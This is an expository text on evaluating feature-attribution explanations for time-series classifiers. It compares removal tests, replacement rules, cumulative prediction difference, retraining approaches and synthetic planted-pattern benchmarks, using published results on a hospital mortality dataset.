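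For the hospital network, one could flatten the steep rise in heart rate and run both models again. If the surrogate's predicted risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 while the network's stays at 0.8, the surrogate's rule doesn't describe how the network made its prediction for that patient.

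## Testing an explanation by removing and keeping inputs

If a map correctly identifies the readings behind a prediction, replacing those readings should change the output, and replacing the others should change it little. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes this test as the most widely used way to evaluate explanations. The test doesn't require a known correct explanation, so it can be used on real recordings such as the hospital data. But the result depends on the replacement values, how many readings are removed, and whether the effects of those readings add up or cancel. On the hospital data, the same method ranked first on one score and last on another.

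### The procedure and its scores

A removal test of a single map has five steps:

1. Record the classifier's probabilities for the original series.
2. Rank the inputs by their importance in the map.
3. Replace the top share, for example 20 percent.
4. Run the classifier on the altered series and record the change.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a random ranking and with the map's ranking reversed.

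For the hospital record, 20 percent is 298 of the 1,488 readings. Replacing that many may change the output whichever readings they are, so the comparison with random readings is essential. If replacing the top-ranked readings lowers the predicted risk by 0.20 and replacing random ones lowers it by 0.18, the map is barely better than chance. The keeping test instead replaces everything except the top-ranked readings and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

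Enguehard used four scores for the hospital data. Suppose the network puts a patient's risk of death at 0.80. The risk is 0.60 after removing the selected readings and 0.75 when only those readings remain:

| Score | Calculation for this patient | Result | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removal | Does the network still predict death? | 1 (yes) | Lower |
| Cross-entropy | −(0.8 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4) | 0.59 | Higher |
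| Comprehensiveness | 0.80 − 0.60 | 0.20 | Higher |
| Sufficiency | 0.80 − 0.75 | 0.05 | Lower |

Each score is then averaged over all patients. "Accuracy" here means the share of patients whose predicted class stays the same. Some other tests compare predictions on the altered inputs with the true outcomes, which mixes up the quality of the explanation with the quality of the classifier. If the network relies on a misleading signal, removing that signal can bring its predictions closer to the true outcomes even though the map correctly highlighted it.

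Accuracy after removal changes only when a prediction crosses the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall in predicted risk from 0.80 to 0.60 has no effect on it, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. Its range is also limited when one class is rare. If the network predicts death for 5 percent of patients, and removing readings only makes patients look more average, accuracy can't fall below 95 percent.

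Comprehensiveness has a different weakness, which is that rises and falls cancel out in the average. If the predicted risk falls by 0.3 for one patient and rises by 0.3 for another, the average change is zero. This may have happened to GradientSHAP, a gradient-based relative of SHAP. When Enguehard replaced the readings GradientSHAP ranked highest with zeros, more predictions changed than for any other method except ExtrMask, yet its comprehensiveness was slightly negative. *Beyond Sufficiency* avoids this problem by measuring the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. For the patient in the earlier example, this distance is 0.20, and it would be the same if the risk had risen to 1.

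Sufficiency can mislead because lower values are treated as better even below zero, although the ideal value is zero. A negative value means that the network is more confident with part of the record than with all of it. A mask that leaves out all evidence against the prediction would produce a negative value, but it would not show how the network arrived at its original confidence of 0.80.

The degradation score compares the map's ranking with its reverse. According to *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Schulz and colleagues introduced it and Šimić and colleagues first applied it to time series. The program removes inputs step by step in both orders and averages the difference in the predicted class's probability:

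| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important removed first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Most important removed first | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The degradation score here is 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1. A ranking unrelated to the classifier should score about 0. Any damage that removing inputs does regardless of their ranking affects both rows, so it largely cancels out of the score.

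Infidelity also uses the size of the map's scores. It multiplies each input's score by the amount by which the test lowers that input, adds up the products to forecast the fall in output, and compares this with the observed fall. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from Yeh and colleagues:

infidelity = average of (forecast fall − observed fall)²

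Infidelity suits gradient maps better than masks because it compares the output change predicted from the scores with the actual change. If a gradient map gives heart rate a score of 0.1 per standard deviation and the test lowers heart rate by two standard deviations, the predicted fall in output is 0.2. If the output actually falls by 0.5, the squared error is 0.09. A mask value of 0.9 can't be used to make such a prediction because it isn't an amount of output per unit of input.

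### How replacement values change the scores

Enguehard ran the hospital test twice, replacing the top 20 percent of readings with each patient's own average and then with zeros:

| | Accuracy, averages | Accuracy, zeros | Cross-entropy, averages | Cross-entropy, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtrMask | 0.981 | 0.943 | 0.118 | 0.318 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.095 | 0.128 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.098 | 0.127 |
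| Dynamask | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| LIME | 0.996 | 0.983 | 0.094 | 0.093 |

ExtrMask comes first in every column, but the size of its lead depends on whether inputs are replaced with averages or zeros. With averages, it changed the predicted class for 1.9 percent of patients, compared with 1.3 percent for the runner-up. With zeros, the figures are 5.7 and 3.2 percent. Integrated gradients and Dynamask are nearly tied on cross-entropy with averages, but integrated gradients is clearly ahead with zeros.

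Every method except ExtrMask and GradientSHAP left more than 97 percent of predictions unchanged, even with zeros as the replacement values. Enguehard's tables don't include a random ranking, so we can't tell whether 97 percent is a good result or just what any 298 readings would produce.

Baer and colleagues (2025) compared six rules for replacing removed values on four single-signal datasets, removing up to half of each series in steps of 2 percent. Zeros and local averages often gave the highest degradation scores, but the best rule depended on both the network and the data. On two of the datasets, random noise worked relatively well for the InceptionTime network, while zeros or local averages worked better for the ResNet network. Maps made from plain gradients often scored near or below zero, no better than a random order.

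Schlegel and colleagues tested 16 replacement rules. On most datasets, no rule changed the predicted class of more than 60 percent of the series. A test that counts class changes would therefore get no information from the remaining series.

Which rule produces the most realistic series depends on how realism is measured. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* compares altered series with real ones on the artificial FreqShapes data. Series filled with zeros were closer to the real data by KL divergence (0.144 against 0.289 for random values), but series filled with random values were closer by maximum mean discrepancy, another distance between two sets of data (0.024 against 0.077 for zeros).

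Two replacement rules can also give identical results. When each series has been standardised separately, its average is zero, so replacing values with that average is the same as replacing them with zero.

### When a mask is trained on its own test

Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted Dynamask's masks for hospital data by replacing readings with each patient's average and maximising the cross-entropy. They then scored the masks using the same replacement and the same measure. Dynamask's lead over methods such as integrated gradients therefore mainly shows how well its search maximised cross-entropy.

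ExtrMask trains on keeping inputs, so the sufficiency score measures almost the same thing as its training objective. Comprehensiveness and accuracy after removal are more independent of that objective, because training never deliberately removes the selected readings. However, training also pushes ExtrMask's replacement values towards zero, and its lead was largest in the test that inserted zeros. The larger lead could come from this similarity, or from zeros removing more information than a patient's own average does.

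A fairer test uses replacement values that were not used to fit the mask. If replacing the inputs Dynamask selected with values from other patients also changes the output, the result is less likely to be an artefact of the averages used in fitting. It also helps to test a mask by removing the selected inputs if it was fitted by keeping them, and vice versa. Neither precaution removes the problem completely, because a mask that relies on a quirk of the classifier may do so under several replacement rules.

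### Effects that cancel

In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang object to removing all the top-ranked inputs at once. Suppose four readings contribute +0.30, −0.30, +0.05 and +0.04 to the predicted probability, which is 0.60, and their effects simply add up. One map ranks the first two readings highest, and another ranks the last two highest:

| Readings removed | Probability after each removal | Change from start to end | Sum of changes |
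|---|---|---|---|
| +0.30, then −0.30 | 0.30, 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| +0.05, then +0.04 | 0.55, 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The usual test prefers the map that found the two least influential readings. Jang and colleagues therefore remove inputs one at a time and add up the changes. They call the sum the cumulative prediction difference, or CPD:

CPD = Σ | f(Xₖ) − f(Xₖ₊₁) |

Here Xₖ is the series after removing the k inputs with the largest absolute scores, and the sum runs from k = 0 to K − 1, where K is the number of removals. The bars denote the sum of absolute changes over all classes. With two classes, any change in one probability is matched by an equal and opposite change in the other, so the published formula would double the figures in the table to 1.20 and 0.18.

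Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the counterpart for unimportant inputs. It uses the same sum but removes the inputs with the smallest absolute scores first, so a lower value is better.

To show that the problem affects real comparisons, Jang and colleagues ranked the hospital readings by integrated gradients in two ways. Ranking by absolute size mixes readings that support the prediction with readings that oppose it. Ranking by signed value puts the supporting ones first. They replaced the top 10 percent with zeros:

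| | Predictions unchanged | CPD, 50 removals |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, absolute size | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| ExtrMask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

Sorting the same attribution scores by sign moved integrated gradients from behind ExtrMask to far ahead of it. Jang and colleagues conclude that the older evaluation metrics favour methods that select inputs with effects in the same direction.

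That isn't always a fault. The signed ranking suits a doctor who wants to know which readings raise the predicted risk, while CPD suits an engineer who wants to find every reading that changes the network's output, in either direction. The two scores measure success at different tasks, and many papers don't say which task their maps are for.

### How TIMING works

Jang and colleagues also propose a method, likewise called TIMING, which needs the classifier's gradients. Integrated gradients scales all values up from zero together, so it can't show what happens when one signal changes while another stays fixed.

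TIMING therefore keeps random segments at their real values. With a mask m, the series at each step is

m × x + (1 − m) × α × x

where α rises from 0 to 1. An input's score is its value times its average gradient over the steps at which the mask didn't keep it.

Two small formulas show the effect. Both signals equal 1, and the mask keeps the other signal half of the time:

| Classifier's output | Integrated gradients, each signal | Other signal always kept | Average for half-and-half |
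|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ × x₂ (both needed) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁ × x₂ (either enough) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores in both cases, while the partly kept path distinguishes jointly necessary signals from redundant ones. However, the scores from the partly kept path no longer add up to the change in output. They sum to 1.5 and 0.5, although the output rises from 0 to 1 in both cases.

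For the hospital data, TIMING uses 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours, each in a single signal, and draws a new set at every step. This takes 0.04 seconds per patient. The printed algorithm wrongly counts overlapping segments separately when it works out how often a reading was kept. With these settings, the divisor for readings in the middle of the record would become negative, so the program that produced the results presumably counts differently.

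The segments add little on this dataset. With zeros as replacement values, CPD after 50 removals was 0.342 for integrated gradients, 0.354 for the best version that kept single random readings, and 0.366 for TIMING. With averages, the figures were 0.172, 0.175 and 0.177.

### The re-test on the hospital data

Jang and colleagues compared TIMING with 13 other methods. All the scores below use zeros as replacement values. The last three columns come from the older tests, which remove or keep 20 percent of the readings at once:

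| | CPD, 50 removals | Accuracy after removal | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.974 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| ExtrMask | 0.204 | 0.932 | 0.234 | −0.084 |
| TimeX | 0.064 | 0.974 | −0.017 | 0.038 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 0.974 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 0.987 | −0.009 | 0.019 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.921 | 0.127 | −0.071 |

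ExtrMask and ContraLSP rank in the top two on all three older scores. On cross-entropy, ExtrMask ranks first and ContraLSP third. On CPD, integrated gradients, a general method from 2017, beats every mask-based method, and ContraLSP ranks last of the 14 methods.

Jang and colleagues suspect that the mask methods give no importance to readings that oppose the prediction. In the CPP test, removing the readings that these methods ranked lowest considerably changed the predictions. The negative sufficiency scores are consistent with this suspicion, since leaving out opposing evidence would raise the network's confidence. But replacing most of a record with zeros also makes the patient look average, which could make the network more confident that a typical survivor will survive.

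The number of removals explains part of the disagreement. Fifty readings are about 3 percent of the record. CPD sums all the changes, so it cannot be smaller than the change from start to end. ContraLSP's comprehensiveness of 0.127 therefore implies a CPD of at least 0.25 after removing 20 percent of the readings, about twenty times its score after 50 removals. Its CPD at 10 percent was only 0.051, so most of the effect must come from the second 10 percent of readings in its ranking.

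Ties between mask values may explain ContraLSP's poor CPD score. ContraLSP pushes its mask values towards exactly 0 or 1, so many readings share the top value and have no meaningful order. If the program breaks ties by position, it removes the earliest hours first, but Enguehard found that this kind of network relies mostly on the latest ones. ContraLSP's score would then suffer because it doesn't rank the readings it selects, which its masks were never designed to do.

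On the other five real datasets, TIMING again had the highest CPD, but its lead over integrated gradients varied. When removed values were replaced with zeros, TIMING scored 1.578 against 0.752 for integrated gradients on Boiler, 0.674 against 0.500 on Wafer, and 0.409 against 0.405 on Freezer, where the standard error was about 0.11.

### The case against CPD

CPD rewards movement, whether or not it leads anywhere. Jang and colleagues warn that a signed method could inflate its score by alternating between supporting and opposing inputs. Suppose the predicted probability is 0.5, and ten readings are equally influential. Five of them raise the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by 2, and five lower them by 2. Counting only one class:

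| Order of removal | Course of the probability | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Five supporting readings, then five opposing ones | From 0.5 to almost 0 and back | 1.0 |
| Alternating | Between 0.5 and 0.12, ten times | 3.8 |

Both orders remove the same ten readings and end at the same probability. The first order scores lower because the probability has little room to fall once it is close to zero. Jang and colleagues ask users not to exploit this, but a method could also benefit from it by accident.

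Small fluctuations also add up. For integrated gradients, a score of 0.342 over 50 removals means the predicted risk of death moved by about a third of a percentage point per removal. Some of this could be noise, but ContraLSP's score of 0.013 shows that removing readings doesn't always move the prediction that much.

CPD also uses unrealistic inputs. Removing single readings one after another creates a series with isolated jumps, and the score adds up the changes in the classifier's output over 50 such series instead of one. Replacing readings with zeros may favour integrated gradients in particular, because that method measures the effect of moving values away from zero, and the test moves them back. But integrated gradients still outscored ExtrMask, 0.243 to 0.154, when the test replaced 10 percent of the readings with averages. TIMING and GradientSHAP tied for first at 0.250.

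Finally, the same authors proposed both the score and the method that scores best on it, and they chose the number of removals, the replacement values and the comparison settings. This doesn't make the score or the method wrong. There appears to be no published direct reply to CPD, and *Beyond Sufficiency*, which came out more than a year later, still removes its selections all at once.

Reporting the total change from start to end alongside CPD would avoid much of the dispute. If CPD is 0.60, a total change of 0.60 means that all the effects have the same sign, while a total change of 0 means that they cancel out.

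### One ranking under three replacement rules

*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, November 2026) compares replacement rules while keeping the classifier fixed. It presents ConceptTime, a classifier that divides a series into segments and describes each by its similarity to a set of learned patterns. The similarities for each segment sum to 1, and the prediction uses only these similarities.

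The deletion test replaces a segment's similarities to the patterns rather than its raw values. No real segment can have zero similarity to every pattern, so Abeywickrama and colleagues added two valid replacements to zeroing. One gives the segment equal, nonzero similarity to every pattern, and the other uses the average similarities at that position in the training data. They removed segments in order of importance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area indicates a better explanation.

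On brain recordings of epilepsy patients, ConceptTime's ranking, which is based on how well each segment matches the learned patterns, scored 0.804 with zeros. With equal similarities, ConceptTime's ranking scored 0.751, GradientSHAP's 0.763 and a random order 0.788. Both rankings beat the random order in this case and with the training averages, so the order of the methods was fairly stable, although the scores shifted.

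The differences are small partly because all rankings start with the complete series and end with every segment replaced, so they can differ only in between. Also, about 80 percent of these recordings show no seizure, so a classifier that always answered "no seizure" would be right about that often.

When zeros replaced the masked values, TimeX and TimeX++ did no better than a random order on either the brain recordings or a dataset of human activities. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest this is because such a structured classifier is hard to explain by masking its raw input. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which read the raw values directly. TimeX and TimeX++ were also not tested with valid replacements, so the zeros may have put them at a disadvantage.

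### Retraining the classifier

A classifier can be retrained on data in which the removed inputs have been replaced, so that the replacement values are familiar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach for images as ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR makes an importance map for every training and test example, replaces the top-ranked inputs in each, and trains a new network on the modified training examples. If the maps identified the important inputs, the new network should be less accurate than the original.

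In the original experiments, removing inputs lowered accuracy far more without retraining than with it. Much of the drop in an ordinary removal test can therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information.

Retraining creates other problems:

- The new network isn't the one the map explains. If a map correctly highlights the heart rate, the new network can learn to use the pulse instead, and its accuracy won't drop.
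- *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR measures which inputs matter for a model's accuracy, not for a particular prediction. It can't check the map of a single patient.
- The gaps can reveal the class. If a method removes early hours for patients who die and late hours for those who survive, the new network can read the outcome from the position of the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that the accuracy a new network can reach depends on how much information about the class the altered data contain.
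- Every method and every share of removed inputs requires a new network. Comparing ten methods at five shares takes 50 training runs.

ROAD, a later variant for images, hides the outline of the gaps by filling them with noisy values interpolated from their surroundings. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), ROAD relies so heavily on the properties of images that it is unsuitable for other data.

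### F-Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues' F-Fidelity test trains only one additional network. It fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on inputs with random gaps, so that the copy learns to handle missing values. The gaps don't depend on any importance map, so the copy can't learn to infer the class from where an explanation method places them.

The test then never removes more than the copy has seen in training. Suppose the training gaps cover up to 10 percent of the hospital record, or 149 readings, and the user wants to remove a random half of each selection:

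| Selected readings | Half of them | Readings removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 298 | 149 | 149 |
| 595 | 298 | 149 (the limit) |

The program compares accuracy before and after removing readings. For the keeping test, it removes up to 149 of the readings outside the selection. This changes the input less than the usual keeping test does, but because most of the unselected readings stay visible, it can't establish that the selection is enough by itself.

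To check the test, Zheng and colleagues needed maps whose correct order was known. They took maps made by integrated gradients and replaced increasing shares of them with noise, on the assumption that more noise makes a map worse. A good test should then rank the maps by their noise. They tried this on activity sensors (PAM) and simulated heating faults (Boiler). On PAM, all the tests found the correct order when averaged over all shares removed. Boiler separated them, as the rank correlations with the correct order show (1 is perfect, with signs adjusted):

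| | Removing | Keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Random partial removal, no further training | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The ordinary removal test worked almost perfectly here, while the ordinary keeping test was nearly useless, probably because keeping 5 percent of a series means replacing the other 95 percent. Conclusions based on keeping (sufficiency) scores therefore deserve more suspicion than those based on removal.

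The experiment doesn't show that F-Fidelity would settle the dispute over CPD, because telling a map from a noisier copy of itself is easier than choosing between two different methods. The fine-tuned copy of the classifier may also learn to rely on the pulse when the heart rate is missing, as a retrained network would, though the shorter training probably changes it less.

Zheng and colleagues also show how the test could indicate the number of important inputs. As the selection grows, the drop in accuracy increases until the selection contains all the most influential inputs. Once the limit on removals takes effect, enlarging the selection spreads the same number of removals over more unimportant inputs, so the drop shrinks. The proof assumes that inputs fall into distinct groups of equal influence and that the map ranks them perfectly.

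### A protocol

For a classifier like the hospital network, a reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Decide what the map is for. To find evidence supporting the prediction, rank inputs by signed score. To find everything the network responds to, rank by absolute size. Masks have no sign, so compare them with other methods on absolute size.
2. Choose two replacement rules in advance, such as the training-set average and values from other patients. At least one should have played no part in making the map. Check that they really differ on the data.
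3. Remove several shares, for example 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent, and also keep only those shares. Break ties at random, and report how many there were.
4. Do the same with the reversed ranking and with 20 random ones. If the map highlights long stretches, the random selections should consist of stretches of the same length.
5. Report the average absolute change in probability along with the share of changed predictions. For removals one at a time, report both CPD and the change from start to end.
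6. Repeat the comparison on a copy of the classifier trained with random gaps. If a method's advantage disappears there, it may have come from unfamiliar inputs.

Steps 3 and 4 take 440 runs of the classifier per patient (five shares × two tests, removing and keeping × two replacement rules × 22 rankings), fewer than the 1,000 needed to fit a single Dynamask mask. Averages over all patients can hide large differences between predicted classes, so the results should also be broken down by class.

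If a method beats the random rankings under both replacement rules, the classifier responds to the inputs that the method selects. If two methods swap ranks when the replacement rule changes, the test hasn't shown that either is more faithful, and the choice between them should depend on which comparison the user needs.

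## Testing an explanation against patterns planted in synthetic data

Removal tests have no correct map to compare a result with, but researchers can create one by planting a pattern in artificial series. They train a classifier to recognise the pattern and measure how well the explanation's map overlaps with it. This requires no replacement values or unnatural inputs. But it assumes that the classifier uses the whole pattern and nothing else, and if that is false, a faithful map gets a poor score.

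### Planting a pattern and scoring the map

For example, a program can generate series of 150 time steps of random noise with a standard deviation of 1. It raises 30 consecutive values by 2 in each series of one class, and 60 in each series of the other. The classifier has to tell the short level shift from the long one. The shift starts at a random time, so its position doesn't reveal the class. The program also records which steps belong to the shift, so explanations can be checked against that record.

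After training, researchers check the classifier's accuracy on new series, compute maps for them and compare each map with the key. AUPRC can measure the overlap, but a random map scores about 0.2 for a short shift and 0.4 for a long one, because the shifts fill those shares of the series. Baer and colleagues, whose data the example comes from, therefore rescale it in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*:

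normalised overlap = (AUPRC − pattern's share) / (1 − pattern's share)

A random map now scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. An AUPRC of 0.6 becomes a score of 0.50 for the short shift and 0.33 for the long one.

### When the classifier reads only part of the pattern

A faithful map can score poorly against a planted pattern. For example, a classifier can work out the length of a level shift from its two edges. A faithful map would then highlight the steps just before and just after each jump, four in all, but only two of these lie inside the shift. For a 60-step shift, the map's precision is 50 percent, compared with 40 percent for random steps, and its recall is 3 percent.

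Baer and colleagues' two networks correctly classified every test series with a level shift of varying length. Yet the normalised overlap for the long shift, averaged over both networks and three explanation methods, was only 0.01. Baer and colleagues think the maps probably concentrate on the points where the level changes, but they didn't test this.

The way they prepared the data allows another explanation. They standardised each series, so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A long shift raises the average more than a short one, and subtracting that average lowers the rest of the series. The expected levels are:

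| | Outside the shift | Inside the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Short shift | −0.31 | 1.25 |
| Long shift | −0.57 | 0.86 |

A network could therefore recognise the class from the background, which the answer key marks as irrelevant. Five of the six overlap scores for the long shift were below zero. This is more consistent with maps that highlight the background than with maps that highlight the edges, although maps with both positive and negative importance scores can fall below chance for other reasons.

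### What the first benchmarks found

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tests ten explanation methods on four types of network. It uses 70 artificial datasets, made by combining ten pattern layouts with seven kinds of background. Each series has 50 signals and 50 time steps. In most layouts, the pattern is a box covering certain signals at certain times, and the values inside it are raised by 1 for one class and lowered by 1 for the other. The paper reports results only for networks with more than 95 percent accuracy.

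The methods usually found the right times but not the right signals. If one signal had a high score at a given time step, almost all the others did too. In many cases the maps were about as good as random ones. The type of network affected the scores more than the explanation method did. For a convolutional network and a box in the middle of the series, plain gradients had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.331. A random selection would have a precision above 0.35, because the standard box contains more than 35 percent of the inputs. The comparison is rough, because Ismail and colleagues weight precision by the size of the scores.

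Ismail and colleagues attribute the inaccurate maps to the mixing of time and signals. When they presented the same data as an image or as one long signal, the maps became accurate. Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, hides each time step in turn and measures how much the map changes. For each time step whose change passes a threshold, it then hides each signal in turn, measures the change again, and multiplies the two results. This raised the score for gradients from 0.331 to 0.399, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the box moved between series. The method needs 50 extra maps to test the time steps and another 50 for each step that passes the threshold. As printed, the algorithm hides a signal at all times at once, so a signal has the same score at every selected step. Multiplying one score per time step by one score per signal tends to produce rectangular maps, which suits a benchmark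 whose planted patterns are boxes.

A network may also need only a few of the inputs in the box. With independent noise, the average of three inputs from the box identifies the class 96 percent of the time, and the standard box contains at least 875. A network that used only those three would pass the accuracy requirement, but a perfectly faithful map of it would have a recall of 0.3 percent. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model might not need every informative input, so they also replaced the highlighted inputs with new values drawn from the distribution that generated the background. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall, so the two kinds of test already gave conflicting results in 2020.

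In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) object to assuming either that a network uses all of the planted information or that it uses nothing else. They also object that when the planted pattern is a constant shift, a network can succeed without learning anything about order in time. In their own dataset, each series has six signals of 500 steps. Two randomly chosen signals contain a burst of fast oscillation lasting 100 steps, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies, each between 10 and 50, add up to at least 60. Some of the other signals contain square waves as distractions.

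This forces a network to learn about time and combine signals, but not in every series. If one burst has a frequency of 50, the sum is at least 60 whatever the other burst's frequency. A faithful map of such a series could therefore highlight only one burst.

Turbé and colleagues avoid the problem by not scoring overlap at all. They rank the inputs by importance, replace them with noise and measure the relative drop in the predicted class's probability. To make the noise familiar, they train the original network on series with random gaps covering up to 80 percent of the input. These are the results on the artificial data, where higher is better:

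| | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Random order | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model, was no better than a random order. Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first in eight of nine comparisons across this dataset and two real ones. As in Ismail and colleagues' tests, the maps looked much better for some networks than for others. However, the scores differ partly because some networks are easier to disrupt.

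Classifiers trained on real data can also ignore much of what defines a class. Turbé and colleagues trained networks to detect right bundle branch block, which shows in several electrocardiogram leads. According to the map from Shapley value sampling, the network relied almost entirely on one lead. That map would have counted as incomplete if it had been scored against the cardiologists' criteria.

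Researchers later tried to make the planted patterns more realistic. *dCAM* (2022) inserts patterns at a random position in two random signals of real recordings, so at least the background is natural. A method can do well on datasets such as FreqShapes just by finding extreme values, as in anomaly detection, so Huang and colleagues included patterns no higher than the surrounding wave. Neither change guarantees that the classifier uses the whole pattern.

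### Overlap and removal can favour different classes

Baer and colleagues compare the two kinds of test directly on synthetic data. Their eight datasets use four patterns: a level shift, a smooth pulse, a sine wave and a rising trend. In four datasets, the pattern lasts 60 steps and has a height of 1 in one class and 2 in the other. In the other four, the pattern has a height of 2 and lasts 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other. Each dataset has 1,000 single-signal series for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing.

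The classifiers were ResNet and InceptionTime. All were at least 90 percent accurate except InceptionTime on pulses of different heights, which was 72 percent accurate. The three explanation methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients and feature occlusion. For the removal test, Baer and colleagues replaced as many time steps as the pattern contains, using either zeros or noise like the background. They measured the degradation score, which compares removing the most important steps first with removing the least important first.

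Overlap between the map and the planted pattern was higher for the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for the weaker or shorter pattern in six. Across individual series, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. A map's degradation score is therefore a poor guide to how well the map locates the pattern.

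The contrast is stark for ResNet on sine waves of different heights, with zeros as replacement values:

| | Overlap, weak wave | Overlap, strong wave | Degradation, weak wave | Degradation, strong wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.219 | 0.357 | 0.511 | 0.043 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.778 | −0.067 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |

A degradation score of 0.778 means that the probability of "weak wave" averaged at most 0.22 while the most important steps were being replaced with zeros, so the network mostly switched to "strong wave". This is strange, because deleting part of a wave should make it look weaker. The network was probably reacting to the zeros, in which case the removal test is also a poor guide to how it classified the original series.

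The conflict also depends on the network, and most of it comes from ResNet. In averages of the study's detailed results for InceptionTime alone, overlap and removal favour the same class in at least five of the eight datasets.

Baer and colleagues had already found such class differences when they compared replacement rules on four real datasets, using five explanation methods. The rules that worked best on average often had the largest differences between classes. The researchers suspect that a network can learn to associate a replacement value with a class. For example, a network that monitors a machine might treat a flat signal as a sign of a fault. Replacing readings with zeros flattens the signal, which moves a prediction of "normal" towards "fault" but leaves a prediction of "fault" unchanged. Even a perfect map would then look useless for faulty machines, though it would look good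 for normal ones.

To make the problem visible, they subtract a penalty from the average degradation score. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between the classes' scores. If both classes are equally common, the adjusted score equals the worse class's score. For example, if one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average and the penalty are both 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0. With more classes, the penalty is half the average difference over all pairs, which can hide one bad class among many good ones. Reporting each class's score separately is simpler and loses no information.

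Neither study included fitted masks such as Dynamask or trained explainers such as TimeX. Applying their results to masks is a reasonable inference, because the suspected causes lie in the classifier and the replacement values rather than in the explanation method. However, nobody appears to have repeated the synthetic study with masks.

### The same conflict for masks

There is separate evidence of a conflict for masks in *TIMING*, which scored them on the Switch-Feature data, where three signals take turns to determine the label. To measure CPD, the test removed the top 10 percent of inputs one after another:

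| | AUP | AUR | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtrMask | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.174 |
| ContraLSP | 0.970 | 0.851 | 0.158 |
| LIME | 0.949 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| TIMING | 0.926 | 0.434 | 0.208 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.433 | 0.196 |
| Dynamask | 0.362 | 0.754 | 0.069 |

ExtrMask and ContraLSP locate the planted inputs best, while TIMING has the highest CPD. Jang and colleagues conclude that the two mask methods get better at finding the planted inputs by explaining the model less well.

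ContraLSP's map can be right about which signal matters and still score poorly on CPD, because CPD also depends on how the map ranks the relevant inputs. Suppose the decisive signal has the values 2.0, 0.1 and −1.5 at three time steps, and the test replaces them with zeros. The answer key counts all three as equally important, so a map that gives each the top score is perfect. But replacing 0.1 with zero hardly changes the output, and a map needs to rank 2.0 first to get a high CPD. One third of all inputs in this dataset are relevant and the test replaces only a tenth, so the order among the relevant inputs matters a great deal. ContraLSP's tied mask values provide little of this ordering, which may also explain its low CPD on the hospital data.

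The conflict isn't universal either. On the hidden-state benchmark, LIME had both the highest AUP and the highest CPD.

### Which test measures faithfulness

Removal is closer than overlap to a test of faithfulness because it compares a map with the classifier's output, while overlap compares the map with the way researchers generated the data. As *TIMING* notes, nothing guarantees that a model uses the inputs that generated the label. Removal still has trouble with unnatural inputs and redundant signals.

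Overlap with the planted pattern is the right measure when the goal is to learn about the data rather than the network. A biologist may train a classifier on brain recordings to discover which stretches distinguish two conditions, and may not care how the network works. A map that covers the whole distinguishing stretch is then more useful than one that marks only its two edges, even if the network uses only the edges. But a doctor who wants to know why a network predicted a patient's death needs a map that shows what the network used.

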